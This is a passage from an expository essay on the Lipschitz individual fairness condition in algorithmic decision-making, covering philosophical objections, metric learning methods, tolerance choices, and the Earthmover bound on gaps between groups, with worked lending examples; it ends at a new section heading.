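Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a firm cuts off most of a group without breaking the condition. Take 1,000 customers, 100 of them from a minority. The metric is based on credit scores and separates people into two clusters that are very far apart. The low-score cluster contains 90 minority customers and 90 majority customers. A bank that is hostile to the minority replaces the loan advertisement for this cluster with an insulting message meant to drive people away. The condition holds because everybody in the cluster sees the same message, but the bank gets rid of 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

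Statistical parity would stop the bank, but it would also make the credit scores useless to it. Nearly all minority customers are in the low-score cluster, so to give them the same chances as the majority, the bank would have to treat the two clusters almost alike, regardless of score.

### Treating everyone equally badly

Fleisher gives two examples of rules that satisfy the condition but still seem unfair. In Universal Rejection, a system advises a college to reject every applicant. This is a constant rule, so it passes, but applicants who would have done well can complain. In High Risk, a system estimates how likely people are to commit another crime, and gives similar people similar scores. Its creators then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The system still passes because the differences between people's scores stay the same.

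The same thing can happen with prices. If the lender's score rule started at 30% instead of 25%, all eight applicants would pay five percentage points more, and the condition would still hold.

A defender could reply that these decisions are unjust, or simply bad, but not unfair. Fleisher rejects this for several reasons. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, so it may be impossible for a decision to be unjust but fair. On many accounts, fairness requires that we can justify our treatment of people to them, and nobody could justify these decisions to the applicants. If a rejected applicant called the decision unfair, we wouldn't feel any need to correct her. Finally, even if the reply succeeds, the condition still permits plainly impermissible decisions, which makes it less useful for improving software.

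The reply has more support than Fleisher suggests. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses a doctor who can help either one person or two others, but not all three. Helping nobody may then be the only fair option, yet the doctor should certainly help someone. On this view, fairness is only one consideration in how we ought to act, and a rule that refuses everyone can be fair but still wrong. Fleisher is still right that, whatever we call this failing, a regulator who wants to protect borrowers from it needs some other standard.

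### Shifting, contracting and folding a score

Universal Rejection and High Risk affect everyone, so neither necessarily discriminates against a group. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) looked for changes that do discriminate against a group. If a score satisfies the condition, applying the same function to everyone's score produces a new score that also satisfies it, as long as the function never moves two scores further apart.

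Räz considers three kinds of function. A shift adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone. A contraction moves scores closer together, for example by giving everyone in some range the same score and moving the scores above it down to close the gap. A fold reverses the order of the scores in a range. For a fold between a and b, the new score is

- x, if x is below a;
- 2a − x, if x is between a and b;
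- x − 2(b − a), if x is above b.

Here is what each does to four credit scores, with a = 600 and b = 650 for the fold:

| Original score | Shift down by 40 | Contraction of 600–650 to 600 | Fold between 600 and 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 570 | 600 | 590 |
| 640 | 600 | 600 | 560 |
| 660 | 620 | 610 | 560 |
| 700 | 660 | 650 | 600 |

After the fold, the applicants who had 640 and 660 rank below the one who had 610, but no two applicants are further apart than before. The scores of 610 and 640 are still 30 points apart, 640 and 660 have gone from 20 points apart to none, and 610 and 700 have gone from 90 to 10. This holds for every pair, because if the scores were printed along a strip of paper, folding it back at 650 and forward again at 600 could not move any two marks further apart.

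A shift preserves the ranking, so it matters only if the lender uses a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 650, a shift down by 40 points turns every applicant between 650 and 689 from an approval into a refusal, which hurts a group with many members in that range. Räz doubts that this is a common danger, since a lender that shifted its scores would probably move the cut-off too. Still, the example exposes a gap in the guarantee, because the shifted score satisfies the condition but the approvals and refusals don't, as with any cut-off. The earlier result that later processing is harmless applies when D compares probabilities of outcomes, but not when we compare scores by subtracting them.

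Whether a fold hurts one group more than another depends on where their members' scores lie. Suppose that groups A and B have 100 people each, and that 20 people in each group score above 650. In the range from 600 to 650, group B has 60 people and group A has 20, both spread evenly. Everyone else scores below 600. The fold lowers scores above the range by 100 points and scores inside it by an average of 50, and leaves those below unchanged. Group B's average falls by 50 points and group A's by 30. Under the contraction, group B's average would have fallen by 25 points and group A's by 15. Räz proved the general result that if two groups have the same share of members above the range, and one is at least as dense as the other throughout it, the denser group's average falls by at least as much as the other's.

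This calculation depends on the two groups having equal shares of members above the range. If 40 of group A's low scorers had scores above 650 instead, group A's average would fall by 70 points, more than group B's. Group B would still suffer most of the damage to the ranking. If no two people in the same group have the same score, the fold reverses the order of all 1,770 pairs among group B's 60 members in the range, compared with 190 pairs among group A's 20.

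Räz calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A lender that follows the folded score lends to weaker applicants from group B ahead of stronger ones, and can later cite their defaults as a reason to avoid the group. The rule that reversed only group B's chances broke the condition, but the fold satisfies it because it also reverses the chances of group A members in the range. A hostile lender must therefore accept harming some of group A and making worse predictions. If the two groups' scores have the same distribution, a fold cannot single out either group.

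A fold is unlikely to happen by accident. Räz thinks contractions are more natural, since a firm might introduce one when it normalizes its scores. Contractions are also harder to notice, because an auditor who checks only that better applicants rank at least as high as worse ones will find nothing wrong.

As one remedy, Räz suggests requiring the ranking to stay the same. Eva discusses another, the inverse Lipschitz condition, which requires the difference in two people's treatment to be at least as large as the distance between them. It reflects the idea that we should treat unlike cases differently, which Eva finds at least as compelling as the original maxim. If a firm has to satisfy both this and the original Lipschitz condition, the difference in treatment must equal the distance exactly. That rules out Universal Rejection, contractions and folds. But when people and outcomes each lie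 on a single scale, the firm can still shift everyone's score, as in High Risk, or reverse the whole scale. The two conditions together also leave the firm almost no freedom to choose its own rule.

### Age limits and other sharp cut-offs

All these examples are rules that satisfy the condition but are unfair, or at least objectionable. They count against the claim that the condition is sufficient for fairness (every rule that satisfies it is fair), but not against the claim that it is necessary (every fair rule satisfies it). Only a fair rule that breaks the condition would refute the second claim. Dwork and colleagues sometimes call the condition their definition of fairness, which suggests that they consider it both necessary and sufficient. Fleisher accepts at most that it is necessary.

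Legal age limits seem to be fair rules that violate the Lipschitz condition. If the driving age is 16, someone who turned 16 today may apply for a license but someone who turns 16 tomorrow may not, even though the two are almost identical in every respect that bears on driving. Fleisher reports this as one of Johnson and Jordan's objections to the like-cases maxim. In their 2025 article, they conclude that the maxim settles far more cases than we would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

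The metric's designers could avoid the conflict by defining people just under and just over sixteen as far apart. But then they would be copying the metric from the rule it is supposed to test, and they could defend any other cut-off in the same way. Introducing driving rights in stages would not help much, since each stage would need a starting date. A lottery in which the chance of a license rose with each month of age would satisfy the condition, but few people would think it fairer than a fixed minimum age.

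A better defense is that the age limit is slightly unfair to the person who turns 16 tomorrow, but we should keep it anyway because a fixed age is easy to check and understand, and hard for an official to abuse. The law often makes such trade-offs. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* observes that courts that follow precedent treat cases as alike when they are in fact different, because doing so serves other goals. This defense relies on the same distinction between what is fair and what is right as the reply to Universal Rejection, so anyone who rejects the distinction there will find it harder to defend the condition as necessary here.

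The defense is also weaker for a lender than for a licensing office. An official checking a birth certificate needs a simple rule, but software that has already calculated a score can vary the size of a loan or its interest rate gradually with almost no extra effort. Convenience is therefore a poor reason to refuse an applicant at 649 and approve one at 650.

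## Who counts as similar

The Lipschitz condition does not specify a metric, so somebody has to supply one, and a different choice can reverse the verdicts in these examples. When distance is the gap between two applicants' scores, the lender's score rule satisfies the condition and its rank rule breaks it. Now suppose distance is the gap between their ranks within their own groups, and each step in rank allows a difference of four percentage points. A1 and B1 each have the best score in their group, so the distance between them is zero. The rank rule now satisfies the condition because it charges both of them 8%, while the score rule breaks it by charging them 7% and 9%.

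Räz describes two extremes. If the distance between every two customers is zero, the firm must treat them all identically. If the distance between any two customers with different records is 1, and differences in treatment never exceed 1 (as with total variation), the condition protects only customers with identical records. A lender that records only scores would still have to treat A2, A3 and B1 alike, because their scores are the same. If it also records names and addresses, no two records match, so every rule satisfies the condition. Räz therefore calls the condition "almost empty" until somebody restricts the choice of metric.

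### Ground truth, agreement and credit scores

Dwork and colleagues say the metric should ideally express ground truth, meaning how similar people really are for the task. In practice, they expect it to be only society's best current approximation, so they want it to be public and open to continual revision, an idea they take from Rawls. They admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their scheme.

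Dwork and colleagues also argue that many institutions already use metrics without publishing them. Colleges combine grades with test scores. Advertisers assume that people who buy one product in one ZIP code resemble people who buy another product elsewhere. Lenders can measure the distance between two people as the difference between their credit scores, though any errors in the scores become errors in the metric. Dwork and colleagues add that a credit score seems to measure quality more than similarity, since it ranks people from worse to better, which a metric that combines several attributes need not do.

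They suggest that machine learning could help measure similarity, especially between two people who both belong to the protected group or both don't. Comparing a member with a non-member may require human insight and knowledge of the field, which the employer who recruited only from economics lacked. One procedure they propose is to build a metric for non-members first, then match each member with a non-member whom experts consider equivalent. The member is then given the same distances to everyone else as that non-member.

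Detecting the most blatant discrimination therefore requires the distances that are hardest to automate. If a firm gives every member of a group worse terms than similar non-members, only comparing members with non-members will reveal it.

### Two admissions systems

Fleisher argues that nobody can build the metric without first deciding what is fair, and compares two universities to show why. Each trains admissions software on its own past decisions. At one, the software learns to favor white applicants over otherwise equivalent Black applicants. This makes it better at picking students who will succeed, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, since the test may be biased and Black students usually have less access to test preparation. Its software learns to do the same.

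Each university can produce a metric under which its software satisfies the condition. The first university's metric puts distance between applicants who differ only in race. The second's places a white applicant with a test score of 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Most people will see a moral difference between the two universities' practices, and Fleisher thinks that even opponents of affirmative action should find the second's better. But explaining the difference requires a view about when race may count, which the idea of similarity doesn't provide.

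The condition is therefore circular as a definition of fairness, because its metric already contains judgments about fairness. For the same reason, a metric from another field may not be usable. Dwork and colleagues suggested starting from AALIM, a project that helped cardiologists find patients similar to the one they were treating. Fleisher doubts that AALIM includes the moral judgments a fairness metric needs. Two patients may have the same heart condition, but that alone doesn't settle whether an insurer should offer them the same policy.

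Fleisher considers the reply that the metric is still useful for collecting moral judgments that people have already made. On this view, the condition no longer defines fairness, but it still has a practical use. Suppose a regulator has decided that lenders may consider debts but not marital status. It still has to find out whether a lender's software follows that decision for 10,000 applicants, and checking an inequality pair by pair is a good way to do so. Used this way, the condition doesn't settle the argument about affirmative action.

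### Learning the metric from data

A lender might try to avoid the moral question by having software find the traits that best predict repayment, then treating applicants as similar if they match on those traits. Eva objects that this software is itself a predictive algorithm, so we have to ask whether it is fair. If we test it with the Lipschitz condition, we need another metric, which raises the same question. If we use some other standard, we have to explain why the lender's own model needs a different one. If we don't test it, we are just assuming it is fair. A public body can stop this regress by deciding which traits may count, but then the metric no longer comes from data alone.

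The data may also support more than one metric. Several models can predict equally well but use the data differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose one model relies on income and another on the length of a person's credit history, and both predict repayment equally well. The income model gives three applicants scores of 80, 80 and 60, and the credit history model gives them 80, 60 and 80. The distance between the first two applicants is zero under the income model and 20 points under the other. Eva sees no principled way to choose between the metrics. A lender that is free to choose can pick the one that permits the rates it already wanted to charge.

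Dwork and colleagues suggested letting customers help decide who counts as similar, perhaps by choosing from a menu of metrics that each protect different attributes. Eva answers that many customers would have no preference and others might choose badly. For example, someone from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations could pick a metric that ignores racial bias, and biased treatment would then count as fair under that metric.

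Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, are more hopeful. They assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and want the metric to capture at least what they agree on. Both of their methods describe each person x by a list of numbers φ(x) and define the distance as

d(x, y) = (φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ Σ (φ(x) − φ(y)),

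where Σ is a table of weights to be learned. If Σ gives no weight to some combination of the numbers, differences in that combination don't count.

FACE learns a similarity metric from groups of people or things that ought to count as alike. Whatever varies most within such a group is presumably irrelevant, so the metric ignores it. EXPLORE learns from pairs that people have labeled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that a judge calls a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the distance between the two. This probability is 100% at distance 0 and about 24% at distance 2. EXPLORE then finds the metric weights that best fit the labels. FACE makes better use of accurate groups, while EXPLORE works better with noisy data.

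In one experiment, the researchers applied both methods to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Embeddings often link African American names with unpleasant words, or women's names with family rather than career. The researchers treated 1,200 popular New York City baby names as alike, then tested for seven such associations. With either method, five of the seven were no longer statistically significant. One link between names and pleasantness shrank from 1.49 standard deviations to about 0.5 but did not disappear. Neither method removed the link between mathematics and male terms.

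In another experiment, the task was to predict from the records of 48,842 people who earned more than $50,000. EXPLORE learned a metric from pairs, and a separate training method used that metric to produce a fair classifier. The classifier's answers were consistent across marital status for 96.6% of people, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, was 79.4%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary model. Only part of the gain in consistency came from the new metric, since the same training method had already reached 93.4% with an older one.

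The researchers did not ask anyone to judge similarity in either experiment. For the income data, they labeled a man and a woman comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less, and labeled any two people on opposite sides of that line not comparable. This rule contains a moral judgment of the kind Fleisher describes. If an employer underpays a woman and her salary falls below the line, the rule makes her comparable to lower-paid men and not to the men who do the same work.

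### Asking people who is similar

A metric can instead be built from a person's judgments. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to do this using the answers of an "arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter must be able to recognize similarity but need not be able to define it. The work is theoretical and involved no human participants.

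The arbiter answers two kinds of question. Whether applicant a is more like b or more like c is fairly easy to say. How far apart a and b are, as a number, is much harder, so the method asks for numbers as rarely as possible:

1. Choose one applicant r as a reference point.
2. Use easy questions to sort all the others by their distance from r.
3. Ask for the distance from r to the first and last person on the list. If the two distances differ by more than a small amount α, split the list in half and repeat for each half. Otherwise give everyone in that stretch the same distance.
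4. Estimate the distance between any two applicants x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.2 apart, because going from r to y through x is never shorter than going directly. With rounding, the estimate is therefore at most α too high. Estimates that are too low are safe for applicants, since they only make the condition stricter. With 1,000 applicants, the sorting takes roughly 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants, or with 1/α if that is larger. Asking for every distance directly would take 499,500 hard questions.

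These estimates can be much too low. Two applicants who are both 0.3 from the reference applicant r could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 apart, but the method estimates their distance as zero, so the lender would have to treat them identically. To address this, Ilvento uses several reference applicants and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

The main results also assume that the arbiter is consistent, never changes their mind, and agrees with any other arbiters. A relaxed version lets arbiters declare a comparison too close to call. Ilvento suggests using the smaller distance when arbiters disagree slightly and having them discuss the case when they disagree strongly. Ilvento regards such disagreement as useful because it concerns specific people rather than abstract principles. The questions of who should be an arbiter and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of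 the arbiters are left open.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) collected human judgments for *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*. COMPAS is a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. The researchers recruited 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant saw the demographic details and criminal histories of the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They rated how likely each defendant was to reoffend within two years on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail.

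The researchers then trained three kinds of metric on 140 of the defendants, treating people with the same or nearby ratings as similar, and tested them on the other 60. They compared these metrics with plain distances, such as one that gives every feature equal weight. The learned metrics were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants, but clearly better at judging which of two defendants was more like a third. When the researchers trained one of the methods on COMPAS's own scores, it got between 29% and 39% of such comparisons wrong, against 31% to 40% for the plain distance. The improvement was never more than five percentage points, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs, though the researchers call it a large margin.

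Even a larger improvement would not have shown that the metric was fair. Participants rated risk but were not asked which defendants deserved similar treatment. They also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, which rewarded good predictions. They disagreed about how to treat people they thought equally risky. Among defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

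More participants would not necessarily help, because people can share a bias. Suppose the true distance between two applicants is 0.1, and every judge adds 0.2 because of the same stereotype, plus a random error. Averaging over many judges removes the random errors but leaves the shared bias, so the average approaches 0.3. Fleisher, who raises this objection, cites decades of psychological research on biases that people don't notice in themselves, and warns that a metric learned from such judgments could make a firm's decisions more biased.

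Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly addressed implicit bias, but Ilvento had already proposed a check. An arbiter first decides whether a trait such as race should affect a particular comparison. If not, other arbiters judge the same people with the trait removed or changed. If their answers differ, the arbiters have to reconcile them. Ilvento doesn't consider this a complete solution, since it is probably impossible to remove every clue to a person's race or sex. Fleisher's remedy is to use group standards alongside the metric, because they can reveal biases that appear only in aggregate. Fleisher acknowledges that moral philosophy also depends on fallible human judgments, so the objection is to relying on a learned metric alone.

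Later work has not removed the obstacle. In 2024 Eva thought it fanciful to expect human judges to choose reliably among the metrics that equally accurate models produce. In 2026 *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* still named access to the metric as the main barrier. Mukherjee and colleagues mention methods that need no explicit metric, only a judge who can point out violations. But a biased judge will overlook violations that the bias makes seem normal.

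### Values without a common scale

Fleisher's most radical objection is that for some tasks no correct metric exists. Bridget and Claire apply to a college with the same grades and test scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee values both community and intellectual achievement, and can't decide between them. If it then learns that Claire has retaken the test and scored 1320, it could reasonably remain undecided. But if the two applicants had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have broken the tie. Fleisher concludes that the committee's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure applies to them.

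To show that this rules out a metric, Fleisher adds an ideal student, Alice, and measures everyone's distance from her. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so they must be equally far from Alice. It can't choose between Bridget and the improved Claire either, so those two must also be equally far from Alice. But the improved Claire must be closer to Alice than the original Claire was, and no three distances can satisfy all three conditions.

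This contradiction arises only because Fleisher treats indecision as equal distance from an ideal. The Lipschitz condition doesn't require that, since its metric limits how differently the college may treat two people and need not rank them. Bridget and the improved Claire could each be 0.20 from Alice, and the old Claire 0.21 from her. Bridget could be 0.1 from either version of Claire, and the two versions 0.01 from each other. These distances are consistent, and they let the committee favor either Bridget or Claire over the other by up to ten percentage points.

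A weaker form of the objection still holds. Somebody has to choose the 0.1 that measures how much charity work differs from a science prize. One fair-minded person might choose 0.05 and another 0.3, and no further fact about Bridget and Claire would show who was right. Fleisher suggests that a partial ranking of similarity might replace the numbers, but it would constrain the college less. Group standards don't have this problem, because they require only knowing who belongs to which group. The problem is also smaller for a lender that cares only about repayment, since it can measure everything it values on one scale.

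### Who sets the tolerance

Even when people agree on who is similar, they must still decide how much difference in treatment to tolerate. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can change which model looks fairest. The paper studies models that make several predictions at once, such as a hospital patient's risk of death and length of stay. Its audit is loosely related to the Lipschitz condition. It compares a prediction about one patient with a different kind of prediction about another, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts any gap above a tolerance δ as a violation. The score is the average amount by which gaps exceed δ.

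Auditors often derive the tolerance δ from distances inside the model they are testing, so a model that spreads patients further apart gets a looser test. On one set of intensive care records, the tolerances derived this way for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A gap of 0.35 would violate the strictest tolerance but pass the loosest. A gap of 0.5 would exceed the strictest by 0.225 and the loosest by 0.084, so the same behavior would look almost three times as bad in one model as in another.

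On another set of hospital records, Ding and colleagues ranked seven training methods, first using each method's own tolerance and then using a shared tolerance of 0.06. One method went from last place to first, another went from sixth to third, and the former leader fell to second. The new order is uncertain because the top three methods had average violations of 0.300, 0.307 and 0.307, and results varied between runs by about as much as these three differ. In a further experiment, on images of rooms, all seven methods had the same tolerance, and changing it from one value to another did not change their order.

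The data contain no loans or prices, but lenders could exploit the same weakness. A lender that derives the tolerance from its own model can pass the audit by spreading its applicants further apart, without changing any interest rates. A regulator that wants to compare lenders has to use the same tolerance, as well as the same metric, for all of them.

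## How large a gap between groups the condition allows

Once a regulator has chosen a metric and fixed its scale, we can calculate how differently a firm may treat two groups without breaking the condition. Dwork and colleagues proved that when D is total variation and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

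For a yes-or-no decision, the gap is the difference between the two groups' average chances of approval. When there are more outcomes, such as the 66 categories that [x+1] used, the gap is the total variation distance between the groups' average probabilities. As with two individuals, this is the largest difference between the groups' average chances of landing in the same set of categories, so we can still treat the decision as yes-or-no, where yes means landing in that set.

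### Moving one group onto the other

In explaining the Earthmover distance, Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, compare the two distributions to mounds of sand. To reshape one mound into the other, we need a plan for how much sand to carry from each place to each other place. Carrying one unit of sand from x to y costs d(x, y), and the Earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

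d_EM(S, T) = the minimum of Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the share of group S that the plan moves from x to y. The shares leaving x must add up to the share of S at x, and the shares arriving at y must add up to the share of T at y.

When people differ only in a score, sorting both groups by score and matching them in order gives a plan with the smallest average distance. The eight loan applicants had scores of 90, 80, 80 and 50 in group A and 80, 50, 50 and 40 in group B. The matched pairs are 10, 30, 30 and 10 points apart, so the Earthmover distance is the average, 20 points, or 0.4 if we again divide score gaps by 50.

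### Why the gap cannot be larger

One proof that the gap can't exceed this distance uses the same pairs. The difference between the two groups' average chances of approval is the average of the differences within the pairs:

¼ [(p(A1) − p(B1)) + (p(A2) − p(B2)) + (p(A3) − p(B3)) + (p(A4) − p(B4))].

The condition limits each difference to the distance between the two people, here 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The gap is therefore at most the average of these, 0.4. Any other pairing also gives a valid limit. Pairing A1 with B4 and A4 with B1, for example, gives 0.7, which is less informative. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the lowest limit. The same argument works for groups of different sizes if we split people into fractions and match those.

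The other half of the theorem is that some rule reaches the limit. Dwork and colleagues prove this with linear programming duality, which pairs each minimization problem with a maximization problem that has the same answer. The maximization problem paired with the sand-moving problem is to assign each person a number so that the difference between the groups' averages is as large as possible, while no two people's numbers differ by more than the distance between them. Some of these numbers could be negative or greater than 1, in which case they can't be used directly as chances of approval. Subtracting the lowest number from all of them makes the lowest one zero and leaves the gap unchanged. If no distance exceeds 1, the highest is then at most 1, and the numbers can serve as chances of approval.

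For the eight applicants, one such rule approves each person with probability (score − 40)/50. The average approval probability is 0.7 in group A and 0.3 in group B, a gap of 0.4.

If distances can exceed 1, the Earthmover distance can overstate the possible gap. Suppose 10% of S is at distance 5 from everybody else, and the rest of S and all of T are at the same point. The Earthmover distance is 0.5, but only a tenth of S can be treated differently from T, so the gap can't exceed 0.1. Counting every distance above 1 as 1 fixes this without changing what the firm may do, because total variation never exceeds 1.

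The pairing argument also works for prices. If the slope is at most λ, the gap between the groups' average prices is at most λ times the Earthmover distance. The lender's score rule had a slope of 0.2 percentage points per point of score, and the groups are 20 points apart, so the gap can be at most four percentage points. Group B pays 14% and group A pays 10%, so the rule reaches this maximum, and no other rule with the same limit on its slope could be worse for group B relative to group A.

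### A case with three scores

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance between two people is the difference between their scores, d = |x − y|. Half of group S has a score of 0.3 and half has 0.5. Half of group T has 0.5 and half has 0.7. To match T's scores, we can move everyone in S up by 0.2, or leave the people at 0.5 and move the other half up by 0.4. Both plans move people an average distance of 0.2, and no plan has a smaller average.

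A lender reaches this limit if it approves each person with a probability equal to their score. The average chance of approval is then 40% in S and 60% in T. People with a score of 0.5 have the same chance in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the other half of each group.

The condition also allows smaller gaps. If the lender raised the chance of approval by half a percentage point for each 0.01 increase in score, the gap would be 0.1. If it gave everyone the same chance, there would be no gap. It could also approve people with a probability of one minus their score, which would put S ahead by 0.2. The condition limits the size of the gap in either direction but doesn't determine which group benefits.

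Dwork and colleagues have a weaker result for the log-ratio. Since the log-ratio is the stricter measure, the gap still can't exceed the Earthmover distance, but they left open exactly how large it can be.

Work on differential privacy gives a tighter limit. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) includes a proof that if the log-ratio between two distributions is at most ξ, their total variation is at most

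(e^ξ − 1) / (e^ξ + 1),

which is always less than half of ξ when ξ is positive. (The same formula appears in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013).) If we apply this to each pair in the pairing argument, the largest group gap under the log-ratio is at most half the Earthmover distance.

In the case with three scores, that lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.1. The largest gap the lender can produce is slightly smaller, about 0.09, and comes from approving people with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities of about 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59. The gap can't reach 0.1 because the chances of people with the middle score have to stay close to those of people with either neighboring score.

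### The loan advertisement

The theorem also explains why the hostile bank in the earlier example could drive away most of a minority without breaking the condition. Dwork and colleagues begin with a non-hostile bank that has two advertisements for loans, one with better terms than the other. To apply the theorem to the same 1,000 customers, let S be the minority, and let the distance between two people be 0 within a credit cluster and 1 between clusters.

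| | Group S | Group T |
|---|---|---|
| High-credit cluster | 10 | 810 |
| Low-credit cluster | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |
| **Share in the high-credit cluster** | **10%** | **90%** |

The bank shows the better offer to everyone in the high-credit cluster and the lesser one to everyone else, so the better offer reaches 10% of S and 90% of T, a gap of 0.8. To make S match T, we would have to move 80% of its members from the low-credit cluster to the high-credit one, a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is also 0.8. The bank's gap is therefore the largest that the condition allows for these customers and this metric.

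Dwork and colleagues say this seems fair in one respect, since people better able to repay see the more attractive loan. The only difference at the hostile bank is that its insulting message replaces the lesser offer. If everyone who sees the message leaves, the minority's share of the bank's potential customers falls from 10% to about 1.2%, or 10 people out of 820.

The hostile bank still satisfies the condition for every pair of customers, because it has not changed anybody's probabilities. It has only changed what the second category of customers sees, and the guarantee still holds after later processing of this kind. Total variation measures how often two people receive different outcomes, not how much worse one outcome is than another, so replacing a reasonable loan with an insult doesn't change the calculation.

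Statistical parity would not distinguish between the two banks either, and would forbid both, since the gap is 0.8 in each case. It would also leave the first bank little room to target offers by cluster. Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer in the high-credit cluster and q the chance in the low-credit cluster. The average chance is 0.1p + 0.9q for S and 0.9p + 0.1q for T, so the gap is 0.8(p − q). Exact parity requires p = q. Even if a regulator tolerated a gap of 0.1, the two clusters' chances could differ by at most 12.5 percentage points.

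The distance between the clusters determines how much damage the hostile bank can do. Suppose it shows the message to as many people in the low-credit cluster as it can, and to no one in the other.

| Distance between the clusters | Largest group gap | Share of S that sees the message | Share of T that sees the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
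| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At distance 0, the bank could still insult all 1,000 people, but it couldn't use credit to pick out the minority.

When the clusters are close, the log-ratio makes this kind of targeting drive away more of the majority. At distance 1, the largest gap falls from 0.8 to about 0.37. To reach it, the bank would have to show the message to about 73% of the low-credit cluster and 27% of the other, driving away nearly a third of the majority and over two thirds of the minority. But a metric designed for the log-ratio can put people much further apart than 1, and at distance 5 a gap of about 0.79 would be possible.

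Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own paper. In the introduction, they list cutting off business with a disproportionately minority segment among the practices that their definition prevents. But in discussing the loan advertisement, they write that if the two groups are relatively far apart, satisfying the condition "may fail to prevent some of the unfair practices". They respond with a modified version that requires parity between the groups but gives up some of the protection for pairs of people from different groups.

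### Which groups the condition protects

Under the condition, the gap in treatment between two groups can be no larger than the distance between their distributions under the metric. The condition therefore guarantees the groups similar treatment only if that distance is small. Whether the distance is fair depends on how the metric was chosen.

The condition permits large gaps between groups that are well separated, as the two clusters show. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review of methods that combine the two, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) correctly observe that strict individual fairness can preserve disparities between groups. But they also suggest that it can reduce disparities when the groups occupy well-separated regions, which gets the relationship backward. Their other suggestion, that the condition helps when a disparity arises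 mainly from inconsistent treatment of similar people, is sounder. If a lender charges members of S more than members of T with the same score, the condition forbids the difference, and removing it can narrow the gap.

The theorem gives the largest gap between groups that a firm may produce, and a firm may always produce a smaller one. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, conclude that individual and group fairness cannot both hold if two groups have very different distributions. This mistakes the limit for a prediction, since a constant rule satisfies both however far apart the groups are. Still, their conclusion is nearly right for a firm that wants to use the differences between people, because in the loan example only constant rules achieve exact parity.

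In one experiment, Zhou altered a set of income records to bring two groups closer to parity, then measured how consistently the resulting model treated similar people. Consistency fell more when the groups started further apart. It was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than in their spread.

One strength of the theorem is that it applies to any two sets of people, including sets that no regulator has named in advance and no law protects. But a small distance between two large groups doesn't ensure a small distance between their parts. Suppose half of S and half of T have a score of 0.2, and everyone else has 0.8. The Earthmover distance between S and T is zero, but a subgroup of S whose members all score 0.2 is 0.3 away from T as a whole, and the condition allows a gap of that size between them.

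A low limit can also give less protection than it seems to when the outcome is rare. If 1% of S is at distance 1 from everyone else, and the other members match T, the Earthmover distance is only 0.01. The firm may still send an advertisement to that 1% and to nobody in T, so anyone who responds to it must belong to S. This example contradicts Dwork and colleagues' statement that a small group gap also limits how much an outcome reveals about membership. Exact parity prevents such inferences.

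Some groups of Americans appear to be far apart on credit scores, a metric that lenders already use. *Credit Access in the United States* (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and found large, persistent gaps by race, class and place. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans. The Earthmover distance between two groups' scores is never less than the difference between their averages, so it is at least 98 points in this case. If a regulator let interest rates fall by 0.02 percentage points for each point of credit score, the condition would permit a gap in average interest rates between the two groups of at least 1.96 percentage points, or $196 a year on a debt of $10,000.

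Yeom and Tschantz propose a limit of a similar form, but they compare outcomes with the trait that matters, which a firm usually can't observe. In their example, a court cares whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only who was arrested again. If the gap in outcomes exceeds the gap in the real trait, they call it disparity amplification. Suppose that groups A and B were equally likely to repay, but biased records had lowered group B's scores by 20 points. With distances based on those scores and a slope of 0.2, the Lipschitz condition would still permit group B to pay four percentage points more. Yeom and Tschantz's standard would permit no gap, but to apply it, a regulator would have to know, or assume, that the groups were equally likely to repay.

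## The argument that pricing needs protection for groups

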